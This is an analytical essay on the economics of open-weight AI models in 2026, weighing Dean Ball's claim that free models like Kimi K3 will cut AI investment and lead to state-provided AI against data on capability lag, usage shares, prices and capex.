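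Four things would have to happen to produce Ball's outcome. Open models would have to push prices too low to pay for training, and other private funding would have to be unable to fill the gap. Governments would then have to pay, and they would have to run the service themselves instead of leaving it to companies. Someone could think each step more likely than not and still reasonably deny that the final result is probable. For illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Each step would need a chance of about 84% for the whole sequence to be as likely as not.

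### How people responded

Many of Ball's critics compared him with Steve Ballmer, who had said in 2000 that Linux had the characteristics of communism. Both men worked for the maker of a closed product and admitted that the free rival was good. But Ballmer used the word to mean that Linux was free, while Ball used it to predict a state takeover. Linux is still a useful counterexample to Ball's prediction, because it became common infrastructure without one, though it never needed a single investment as large as a frontier training run.

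The AI researcher Minqi Jiang reversed the comparison, describing open models as anarchist and closed ones as nearer to communism. This resembles Peter Thiel's remark in 2018 that AI is communist because it centralises control. Jiang's comparison describes control of a model after its release well, but it fits ownership less well. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies competing for customers, and a single company decided how to train K3 and set the terms of its licence.

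Jeff Jarvis, a journalist and media critic, mostly made fun of the warning. In *AI Communism*, a post on his blog BuzzMachine, he called it shriller than the New York Post's alarm about the "bus-and-grocery socialism" of Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, who had campaigned for free buses and city-owned grocery shops. The joke points to a weakness in the phrase "AI communism", since a city can open a few grocery shops without abolishing supermarkets, and many countries provide some services publicly without being called communist.

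Some critics answered a simpler argument than the one Ball had made. tombedor.dev's *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* quotes his sentence only as far as "public good", leaving out the part about the state, and then mocks him for fearing "freely available AI for anyone". The author, Tom Bedor, is more persuasive on who might pay for open models. Companies often share the cost of software's lower layers and compete on the layers customers notice. Besides chip makers such as Nvidia, he points to start-ups that can give away a model and sell help in adapting it. He also suggests that Google and Meta might fund free models without advertising if OpenAI's new advertising business began to threaten theirs. If enough companies have motives like these, private money could replace some of the sales revenue developers lose, and governments would not need to pay for everything.

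Bedor also doubted that governments could suppress open models. He recalled that the United States treated encryption software as military technology in the 1990s and allowed Netscape to export only a weakened version of its SSL system. The weaker version was easier to obtain, so even many Americans used it. The comparison works well for small models that run on a laptop. But a government could more easily discourage the use of K3, because few organisations have 64 suitable chips and most customers will go through a handful of cloud companies that regulators can pressure.

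Ball's economics also had defenders, including Lambert, one of the best-known American advocates of open models. He wrote on Interconnects that strong open-weight models reduce closed developers' profit margins. This leaves the developers with less profit to reinvest, and it makes raising money harder because investors expect the companies to be worth less in the long run. Both effects would slow progress towards the most powerful AI. However, Lambert expected OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies, so he did not concede that open models would end the private market.

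Lambert considered the slowdown "a net good for society" because it would give people more time to deal with new capabilities and leave less power in the hands of a few companies. He also expected open models to spread AI through the economy, though slowly, by letting ordinary businesses build specialised tools cheaply. He added that this benefit could disappear if closed models got so far ahead that a general closed model outperformed a customised open one. He thought the comparison with communism "missed the mark" and that using the word without explanation had caused much of the anger. Ball did give a short explanation, but he did not say how a free model would lead to a state service. Lambert also described him as predicting an inevitable outcome, whereas the post called it "probable".

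A socialist response predicted much the same fall in prices as Ball did. In the World Socialist Web Site's *The specter of “AI communism”* (2026), Evan Blake argued that American companies had invested on the assumption that frontier AI would stay scarce, so that a few of them could collect rents, meaning income above what it costs to supply a product. If anyone can copy the best models, Blake wrote, prices must fall towards the cost of electricity and chips, and "what evaporates is the rent". Blake thought this fall in prices exposed a bubble, whereas Ball feared it.

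Blake's argument depends on what counts as rent. Some of the income he expects to vanish is profit from scarcity, and losing it would not harm the public. The rest pays for research and training, and someone would have to replace that funding if people wanted better models.

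## Capability lag, use and prices up to December 2026

Ball and Blake both expected free weights to push the price of AI down towards the cost of computing. For that to happen, an open model has to be good enough to replace a closed one, customers have to switch to it, and closed developers have to cut their prices or lose sales. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence about the first two conditions and much less about price cuts.

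### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. They take an open-weight model's score on a test and find the date when a closed model first reached that score. The capability lag is the number of days from that date until the open model's weights came out.

Raschka (2026) made this calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached almost six months earlier.

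| Open-weight model | Weights published | A closed model reached the same score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

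An open model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had been selling K3.1 Pro through its API since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

Earlier estimates are similar, although they rest on different tests. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured the lag on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October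 2025 and four months from January to May 2026.

That four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from random samples of the results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The choice of rule matters, for example, for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. Its best estimate of 151.6 lies between the scores of GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), but its plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3 also includes the score of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released six weeks before Kimi K2.6.

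Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method and estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It draws on data from METR, an organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

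It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index since the summer of 2024 and found that it reached zero on that date. The title was partly a joke. When Dborin repeated the exercise for 18 tests, the average lag stayed just under five months throughout, and much of the models' improvement had been in coding. On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

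A single release can also change the measured lag a lot. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, on the main Artificial Analysis index. Raschka gives 130 days for R1, which came out less than a month later, though on a different index. A trend that starts with V3 will make open models' progress look rapid, while one that starts with R1 may look flat.

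Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on nine tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on eight tests with private questions. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only about 110 results, but Epoch also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. The three-month figure for Kimi is therefore more likely too low than too high.

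Unreleased models also distort the measured lag, because Raschka and Epoch can only compare models that outsiders have been able to test. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an open model matches it three months after it goes on sale, the published lag is three months but the company's real lead is six. This matters a lot for judging who is ahead in research, but less for competition, because customers cannot buy an unreleased model.

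An average also hides differences between kinds of work. Kimi K3 led every American model in Arena's front-end coding tests in July, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that many of the best improvements in closed models feel "totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". If he is right, the gap may be larger than any of these figures suggest for customers with unusual or very long tasks.

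### Who uses open models

Open models were not popular at first, even though they were only a few months behind closed ones. Nagle and Yue studied the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when it handled just under 1% of the world's spending on API access to language models. Open models processed about 21% of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models took in $2.7 million through the platform, while DeepSeek's, the most successful of the open models, took in $76,000.

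Price does not explain this, because open models were much cheaper. They averaged 23 cents per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 for closed models, and scored about 90% as well on GPQA. When Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and test scores, the open ones were still used 63% to 88% less. Nagle (2025) suggests several reasons in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. Teams have built their software around a particular model's behavior, and many trust a familiar supplier or have not heard of the newest open models. Closed developers can also offer contractual guarantees, and some customers are wary of models from China.

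Nagle and Yue then estimated what customers could have saved. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a given test, and calculated what the same tokens would have cost on that model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost 18 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2. In their middle estimate, switching wherever possible would have cut spending on OpenRouter by about 71%. The same saving across a worldwide market of $35.1 billion in 2025 would be $24.8 billion a year.

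This is an estimate of how much customers paid for things other than test scores. If a company stays with GPT-4.1 because it handles the company's own documents better, or because OpenAI accepts legal liability, the extra money is not wasted. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and also that scaling up from 1% of the market requires a strong assumption. Their reverse calculation better indicates how much open models were saving people. Without open models, the people using them would have had to pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year more for closed models of at least equal quality, which is at most a twentieth of the headline figure.

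According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models' share of the platform's tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending. If those shares describe the same period, the average closed token cost about ten times as much as the average open one. Open models' share of spending had nonetheless grown from about 4% to over a quarter, though this comparison is rough because Nagle and Yue calculated revenue from list prices.

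The token share rose so much partly because of agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. An agent usually sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at each step. In October 2026 the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request that OpenRouter classed as human. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests. A cheap open model that processes the same files repeatedly all day therefore adds many more tokens to the total than an expensive closed model that answers one difficult question.

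OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show the same pattern for individual models. In the week to 7 December 2026, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens, about six times as many as any other model. Seven of the top ten models came from Chinese companies. The other three were American: the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (fourth) and GPT-6 Luna (sixth), and Nvidia's free Nemotron 3 Ultra (ninth). Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model closest to the frontier, came seventh with 5 trillion tokens, less than a fifteenth of the DeepSeek model's total. Most customers who choose an open model evidently want one that is cheap and good enough.

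OpenRouter's users also switch models quickly. Only three of the top ten models in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) from early September were still there in December, though newer versions from the same company had replaced several of the others. Changing models on the platform takes one line of code, so a lead in use may not last long. The country of origin has been more stable. Chinese models led the rest for 30 weeks in a row up to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

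OpenRouter warns that its rankings cover only the traffic it handles. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who run models on their own machines. The first two groups use closed models and the third uses open ones, so the omissions partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much. Nagle and Yue thought OpenRouter's customers were probably more willing than most to try open models, since they had chosen a service designed for switching between models.

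Open-weight models also gained share on a second platform, though their share was lower there. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a similar gateway for software already in use by customers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, with under 4% of spending. In July, Vercel recorded 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the share of tokens had reached 56% by August. Some of this growth came from open-weight models directly replacing closed ones. In July, Google's share of tokens in personal-assistant apps fell by more than half, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek.

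Download figures differ because they include people who run models themselves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted each user at most once a day and generally ignored downloads more than a year after a model's creation, to exclude old models that automated software keeps fetching. Over the whole period, American developers had 27.5% of downloads and Chinese developers 6.3%. Among models created in the final year, Chinese developers had 17.1% and American developers 15.8%.

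People with no affiliation had the largest share of those newer models, at 33.8%, ahead of either country. International or online groups had another 23.8%. Many of these people and groups compress or adapt a model that a large company trained, so the national figures understate how much everyone depends on a few developers.

Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but thought the company had too few customers and that its figures were skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. Their own measure, by contrast, leaves out closed models and people who pay a host to run an open model. It also counts a hobbyist who tries a model once the same as a company that serves it to a million people.

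### The price of a finished task

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per finished task if it uses more tokens. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30. Ignoring input costs, Kimi K3 was cheaper for a given task only if it used less than twice as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Failed attempts raise the price further. If an attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *s*, a finished task costs *a*/*s* on average, assuming the customer can spot failures at no cost and try again. Suppose K3 writes 30,000 tokens for 45 cents and succeeds 60% of the time, while Sol writes 20,000 for 60 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. A finished task then costs 75 cents with K3 and 67 cents with Sol. These success rates are invented, but they show how a model at half the price per token can cost more per finished task.

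Input adds much more to an agent's bill than output does. According to OpenRouter, 99% of the tokens agents used in October were input. Hosts charge less for cached input, which is text they have already processed and stored. On average, an ordinary input token cost nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. If 90% of an agent's input is cached, output makes up about a seventh of the bill. The price of cached input and the share of input the host reuses therefore matter more to the agent's owner than the $15 and the $30.

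Most published comparisons use list prices. Mozilla, for instance, put the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September at 60% of the price per token, but the ratio may differ per task. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones. The analysis did not match models by ability, so part of that difference reflects size and quality.

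### Whether closed developers cut their prices

Competition affects the price of open models. In 2025, Nagle and Yue found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, each free to set its own price. Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, which all charged the same price. Open models with more sellers tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of sellers accounts for about 5% of the variation in log prices.

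The same contrast appears in overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026), which recorded list prices daily from 22 August to 19 November 2026. Open-weight models accounted for 709 of the 732 changes. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of closed models, so closed developers rarely adjusted the price of a model already on sale. Some of the changes were increases, and four in ten returned a model to an earlier price. The count began almost four weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights, so it would have missed any immediate response.

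Closed developers can also lower prices by launching a cheaper model. OpenAI's Sol is the most suggestive case. GPT-5.6 Sol was more expensive than K3 in July, but by October its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost 60% less for input and 67% less for output, which made it cheaper than K3.

The timing fits a response to Moonshot, but there are other explanations. Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper anyway. If Amodei's estimate of a fourfold fall each year applies here, costs would have dropped by about 29% in three months, which is less than half of the cut. The rest could come from competition with Anthropic and Google, or from a switch to a smaller model under the same name. These causes can't be told apart from a single price. A price cut to an existing closed model soon after an open release would be better evidence, especially if the cut were largest for the kinds of work the open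 model did well.

There was little sign of that in 2025. Between May and September, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and OpenAI itself all released strong open-weight models, yet Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models hardly changed. They still think cheap open models probably stop closed developers from charging more. That is plausible, but it is hard to observe price rises that didn't happen. The Stochastic Parrot found no measurable change in the gap between closed and open prices from 2023 to 2026, but its margin of error ranges from the gap shrinking by 23% a year to growing by 86% a year.

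The prices customers paid fell much faster than list prices. OpenRouter's average price per million paid tokens fell 84%, from 88 cents in early January 2026 to 14 cents in late November. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the same data, attributes 33% of the fall to reuse of cached input, 28% to customers' moves to cheaper open-weight models, 16% to a larger share of input tokens, and only about 3% to new models that launched at lower prices. So open models lowered the average price mostly because customers switched to them, and much less because anyone cut prices in response.

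Vercel's figures support the same conclusion. In July, open-weight models had 36% of its tokens and about 9% of spending, so a token from an open model cost roughly a quarter of the average price per token, and one from a closed model about 1.4 times the average. The open-weight share then rose to 56%. With both prices unchanged, that shift alone would have lowered the average by about 23%, close to the actual fall of 23.2% in August.

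## Do open weights reduce investment in AI?

Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that cheap open models discourage companies from building the next generation of AI, concluding in a post on Kimi K3 that "open-weight models deter further AI capex" (reposted by onusoz, 2026). Ball did not explain how, but Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects that lower margins leave closed developers with less to reinvest and make investors warier, so capex grows more slowly than it otherwise would.

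Open models can have this effect without taking many customers. The technology analyst Nick Patience argues that "they don't need to win market share to set the price" (Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*), since a customer who could switch can demand a discount. Some buyers were considering switching before K3 came out. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

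### How long a model has to stay ahead

A developer makes most of its profit from a new model before a free one catches up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $3 billion on training a model and sells it for 12 months. After paying for inference, it earns $400 million a month until an open model matches it, and $100 million a month after that. If the open model arrives after *L* months, the company's profit in millions of dollars is:

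400*L* + 100(12 − *L*) − 3,000 = 300*L* − 1,800

The company loses $900 million if an open model catches up in three months, breaks even if that takes six months, and makes $1.8 billion if no open model catches up all year.

Investors have to guess the lag before they commit money. If they think lags of three and nine months are equally likely, they expect to break even on average. If they then raise the chance of a three-month lag to 70% after a strong open release, they expect to lose $360 million and may refuse to pay for the model. Published estimates of the real lag run from about two months to ten, depending on the test, so the decision to invest depends heavily on which estimate investors believe.

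The company can still break even with a three-month lag if its later profit doubles to $200 million a month. That could happen if lower prices attract many new customers, or if existing customers don't bother to switch.

It could also try to stay further ahead. Extending its lead from three months to six is worth $900 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on the extra research. A company with no rivals would earn $400 million a month anyway, so it would have less reason to hurry. Competition from open models therefore reduces the total profit from a model but increases the reward for staying ahead, and it is impossible to tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Competition among closed companies has the same two effects, so open models account for only part of each.

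Anthropic seems to be in this position. According to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), models it released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Lorica points out that cutting research might improve the company's margins for a while but could give competitors an opening.

### Thompson's commodity market

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought people had overreacted to K3, at least on the economics. He argued that AI is becoming a commodity for many tasks, because a buyer who gets the right answer does not care which model produced it. In his example, three suppliers can each make ten units, buyers want 25 units at $20, and the highest-cost supplier only covers its running costs.

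Thompson's example has no open model, but one is easy to add. Suppose the three original suppliers are closed developers, and a fourth company, which can also supply ten units, starts running a free model at a cost of $12 a unit.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Profit before the host arrives (price $20) | Profit with the host, 25 units wanted (price $15) | Profit with the host, 35 units wanted (price $20) |
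|---|---|---|---|---|
| First closed developer | $10 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Host of the open model | $12 | none | $30 | $80 |
| Second closed developer | $15 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Third closed developer | $20 | $0 | $0 (no sales) | $0 |

If buyers still want 25 units, the three cheapest suppliers can provide them all and the price falls to $15, saving buyers $125. The closed developers' combined profit falls from $150 to $50, out of which they have to pay for training. The host earns $30 and has no training to pay for. But if buyers want 35 units at $20, the third developer is still needed, so the price stays at $20 and none of the developers loses profit.

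Thompson thought the market in July 2026 was more like the second case. There weren't enough chips to meet demand for the frontier models, so Anthropic and OpenAI could charge far more than they otherwise would have. He suspected that Chinese models looked cheap only because of those high prices, and doubted that they cost less to run. Ball was also unsure that K3 was cheap to run, because he found it "very token hungry". Wing VC's *Kimi* put K3 at 94 cents per benchmark task, against 55 cents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 31 cents for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. In the example, a host with costs above $20 a unit would sell nothing if buyers wanted only 25 units.

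The host also needs chips. During a shortage, it mostly competes with closed developers for them and adds little to the total supply, so much of the profit goes to chipmakers.

Thompson expected closed developers to cope with lower prices even after the shortage ends. He thought their fear of open models dated from a time when training used more chips than inference, so developers had to charge a lot for each answer to pay for the next model. He expected inference to grow much faster than training, which would let them make up for lower prices by selling more.

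If a developer spends half its revenue on inference, a 30% price cut means it has to sell two and a half times as many answers to earn the same profit. Without better chips or software, it would also need two and a half times as many chips to compute them. Lower prices could therefore increase capital spending while making each answer less profitable, which is the opposite of what Ball predicted.

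Thompson also thought closed developers had advantages that free weights would not remove. People tend to stay with the first coding tool they learn, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A company that answers many questions also collects data it can use to improve its next model, although it loses this advantage when customers run open models on their own machines.

### Investment elsewhere in the economy

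Kristian Stout objected more broadly in Truth on the Market, arguing that when one layer of technology becomes a commodity, investment can move to other layers. Linux, for example, became the basis for Android phones and much of cloud computing. He also argued that Ball cannot consistently claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open models will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. Stout reasoned that if customers keep paying for frontier models, free substitutes are not much of a threat, and if they switch, the better model was not worth its price.

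This part of the objection overlooks timing. In the break-even example, customers value the new model enough to provide $400 million a month in profit, but the company still loses money if the lag is three months. A customer who switches in the fourth month compares two existing models and has no reason to consider who will pay for the next one. The point about Linux is stronger, but it concerns investment in the economy as a whole. Companies could invest heavily in phones, robots and business software that use AI while spending less on frontier models.

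Lambert expected both slower spending at the frontier and wider use of AI in the economy. He described the wider use as an exponential that starts much more slowly but could end up bigger.

Investors have already put money into companies that run open models for customers. One of them, Fireworks, went from a valuation of $4 billion to $17.5 billion in seven months, according to Wing VC. Such companies need data centres too, so open models could reduce spending on frontier training without reducing total capex. Ball's argument is therefore more convincing about training than about capex in general.

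### Spending since July 2026

The companies that build most of the data centres did not cut their plans after K3. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capex between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined forecast for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July.

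In October the top of that range fell by $5 billion, but only because Microsoft expected other companies to deliver computing capacity late. Executives told investors that spending would rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars that year. Those plans are better evidence than the third-quarter total, because much of that money probably went on data centres and chips that the companies had ordered before K3 existed.

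Nvidia sells many of the chips. Its revenue for the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and it kept 74.8% of that after the direct cost of its products (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). It was therefore collecting a large share of the industry's profit.

Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, which has an extra week (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). Revenue per week would therefore rise by only about 4%, whereas quarterly revenue had just risen by 20%. But Nvidia's longer-term plans suggest that it does not expect a slump. It raised its forecast for revenue growth in the next financial year to about 75% (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026)). Its commitments to buy from suppliers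 also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion.

Nvidia's data-centre sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses grew by 195% in a year, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 71%. The first group includes companies that rent chips to users of both open and closed models, so the figures cannot show how much of the growth came from open models. Nvidia has also agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which suggests it thinks open models have a future.

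### Revenue and margins at the closed developers

Ball's argument starts with lower margins, and the best evidence about margins comes from Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In early 2025, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, including training new models. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 per dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million, or 8% of revenue, according to Lorica.

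Serving customers was much more profitable than that 8% suggests. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85%, according to 许's Chinese account of their discussion, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. At that margin, an answer that sells for $1 costs 15 cents to compute. Anthropic could therefore cut prices sharply without losing money on each answer, but it would have much less left for research and training.

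The second quarter ended before K3 came out. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second, according to Patience. Growth had slowed sharply from about 147% the quarter before. The timing is consistent with competition from K3, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to other causes, including a strong new OpenAI model, customers' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, and Anthropic's rules on keeping data from its Fable models. The operating margin was 11%, but Anthropic adjusted that figure, so it may not be comparable with the 8%. There is no sign yet that Anthropic's margins have fallen, so it is hard to argue that open models have already reduced what it can invest.

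OpenAI's position is less clear because it has not published audited accounts. In October the Financial Times reported that the company's annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion reported earlier. Patience notes that shares in chip makers and smaller cloud companies fell on the news. The fall in share prices supports a later step in Ball's argument, because investors evidently expect AI developers' revenue to pay for the chips. It does not show that open models caused the lower revenue figure.

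### Whether investors became warier

Investors were willing to pay more for Anthropic after K3 than before it. They valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to Huxiu's *807亿美元账面亏损与首次单季盈利同时出现，Anthropic为什么选择在此刻IPO？* (2026). By October some were discussing a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The shares started trading on 19 November and closed that day at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported.

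Some other AI companies found it harder to raise money. Shares in CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy chips that it rents out, fell 15.5% on 14 October, and yields on some of its bonds rose above 15%. Patience attributes this to poor inflation figures that made investors expect higher interest rates, and does not mention open models as a cause.

Investors' expectations could matter more in 2027 because the largest companies are running short of spare cash. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (the money left from their operations after capital spending) fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald, and three of the four had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Until recently, they could pay for data centres out of profits from advertising, shopping and cloud services, whatever happened to the price of AI. If they have to borrow more,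 lenders will want to know whether customers will pay enough to use the new data centres.

Anthropic is one of the largest such customers. Huxiu counts about $637 billion in its long-term commitments to buy or rent computing power, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $67 billion, so it needs many more years of growth to pay for these commitments. A steep fall in prices would therefore also hurt the cloud companies that are building for it. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand at the time of the filing, and analysts at SemiAnalysis said some of its agreements committed it for only 90 days. It could probably keep investing for some time even if its margins fell.

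### Measuring investment that did not happen

Ball was comparing investment with what companies would have spent if there were no strong open models, so rising investment does not refute his claim. The four largest spenders' capex rose from about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $210 billion a year later. If it would otherwise have doubled to $228 billion, open models reduced it by $18 billion in that quarter, and the published accounts would not show the reduction. The figures do count against the stronger prediction that a model like K3 would quickly end the boom.

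Share prices offer a partial test because they respond quickly to surprises. Technology shares fell on 17 July, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, but The Business Engineer attributes the fall to months of geopolitical damage to the hardware supply and argues that cheaper models increase demand. One day can't settle the question. A consistent pattern over many releases would be more convincing, especially if companies that depend on closed developers lost value each time while hosts of open models gained.

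Researchers could also compare different kinds of work. Open models have almost caught up with closed ones in building websites but are further behind in cybersecurity. If Ball is right, closed developers should see their margins shrink first in web development and should move research money from there to areas where they still have a long lead. Developers do not publish accounts in such detail, so outsiders cannot yet check this.

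The most direct evidence would be a developer that cancelled or shrank a training run because of an open release, or an investor who withdrew for that reason. Companies rarely announce such decisions, but now that Anthropic is publicly traded, outsiders can at least follow its quarterly margins as new open models appear.

### Why some people would welcome a slowdown

Less investment would not necessarily be a loss. Suppose five companies each spend $3 billion to build roughly equal models within a few months of one another. Customers benefit from the competition, and five attempts are more likely to succeed than one, but much of the $15 billion pays for the same work five times. Part of each company's reward also comes from taking customers from the other four, which does nothing for the public. If a published model saved the companies some of that duplication, investment would fall without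 much harm.

A slower build-out would also limit the damage if demand for AI fell short of expectations, because companies would have borrowed less. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, warned in October of "short-term vulnerabilities" from rising interest rates.

Other people want more time to make AI safe, which was one of Lambert's reasons for calling the slowdown good for society. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow down on its own and thinks the whole industry would have to slow down together. Competition from open models might slow all closed developers even if they made no agreement to slow down.

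A slowdown caused by lower investment would be a poor substitute for a planned pause, though. As Nick Bostrom's argument about the race implies, shorter leads would leave developers less time for safety work, and lower profit margins would leave them less money for it. Nobody could decide when the slowdown began or ended, either. Ball suspected that some accelerationists like open models for a related reason, that the models are "effectively ungovernable". If he is right, these accelerationists accept lower investment to keep AI out of governments' control, while people who want a slowdown for safety mostly want more control over AI.

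## Would open weights lead to AI provided by the state?

If open models reduce the profits that pay for training, somebody else has to pay for the next generation of models. Dean Ball expected the government to do so. But the state would end up providing AI only if companies stopped training models they cannot charge for, no other private funder took over, and the government ran the service as well as paying for the training.

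Ball's evidence came from his time at the White House. In the full post, as onusoz copied it, he recalled that accelerationists had lobbied him for a federal data centre with an "eleven or twelve-figure" budget, meaning at least $10 billion and possibly hundreds of billions. Start-ups would have trained models there at a subsidised price and then given them away. The lobbyists told him that AI could not progress otherwise. His account shows that some supporters of open models want public money, but start-ups would welcome cheap computing even if they could pay for it in other ways. The lobbyists were also asking the government to help private companies rather than run the service itself.

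Private parties, not only the state, can supply public goods, and Truth on the Market gives open-source software as the standard example. Ball's conclusion therefore depends mostly on whether private money for open models would run out.

### Companies that sell something else

Nvidia has an obvious motive to pay for open models, because anyone who runs one needs chips. *英伟达开源战略升级*, an article by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that if thousands of smaller companies ran open models, Nvidia would depend less on a few buyers who can bargain hard or leave. Three direct customers provided 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026, although some of them may be manufacturers or distributors buying for others. Amazon and Google also make their own AI chips.

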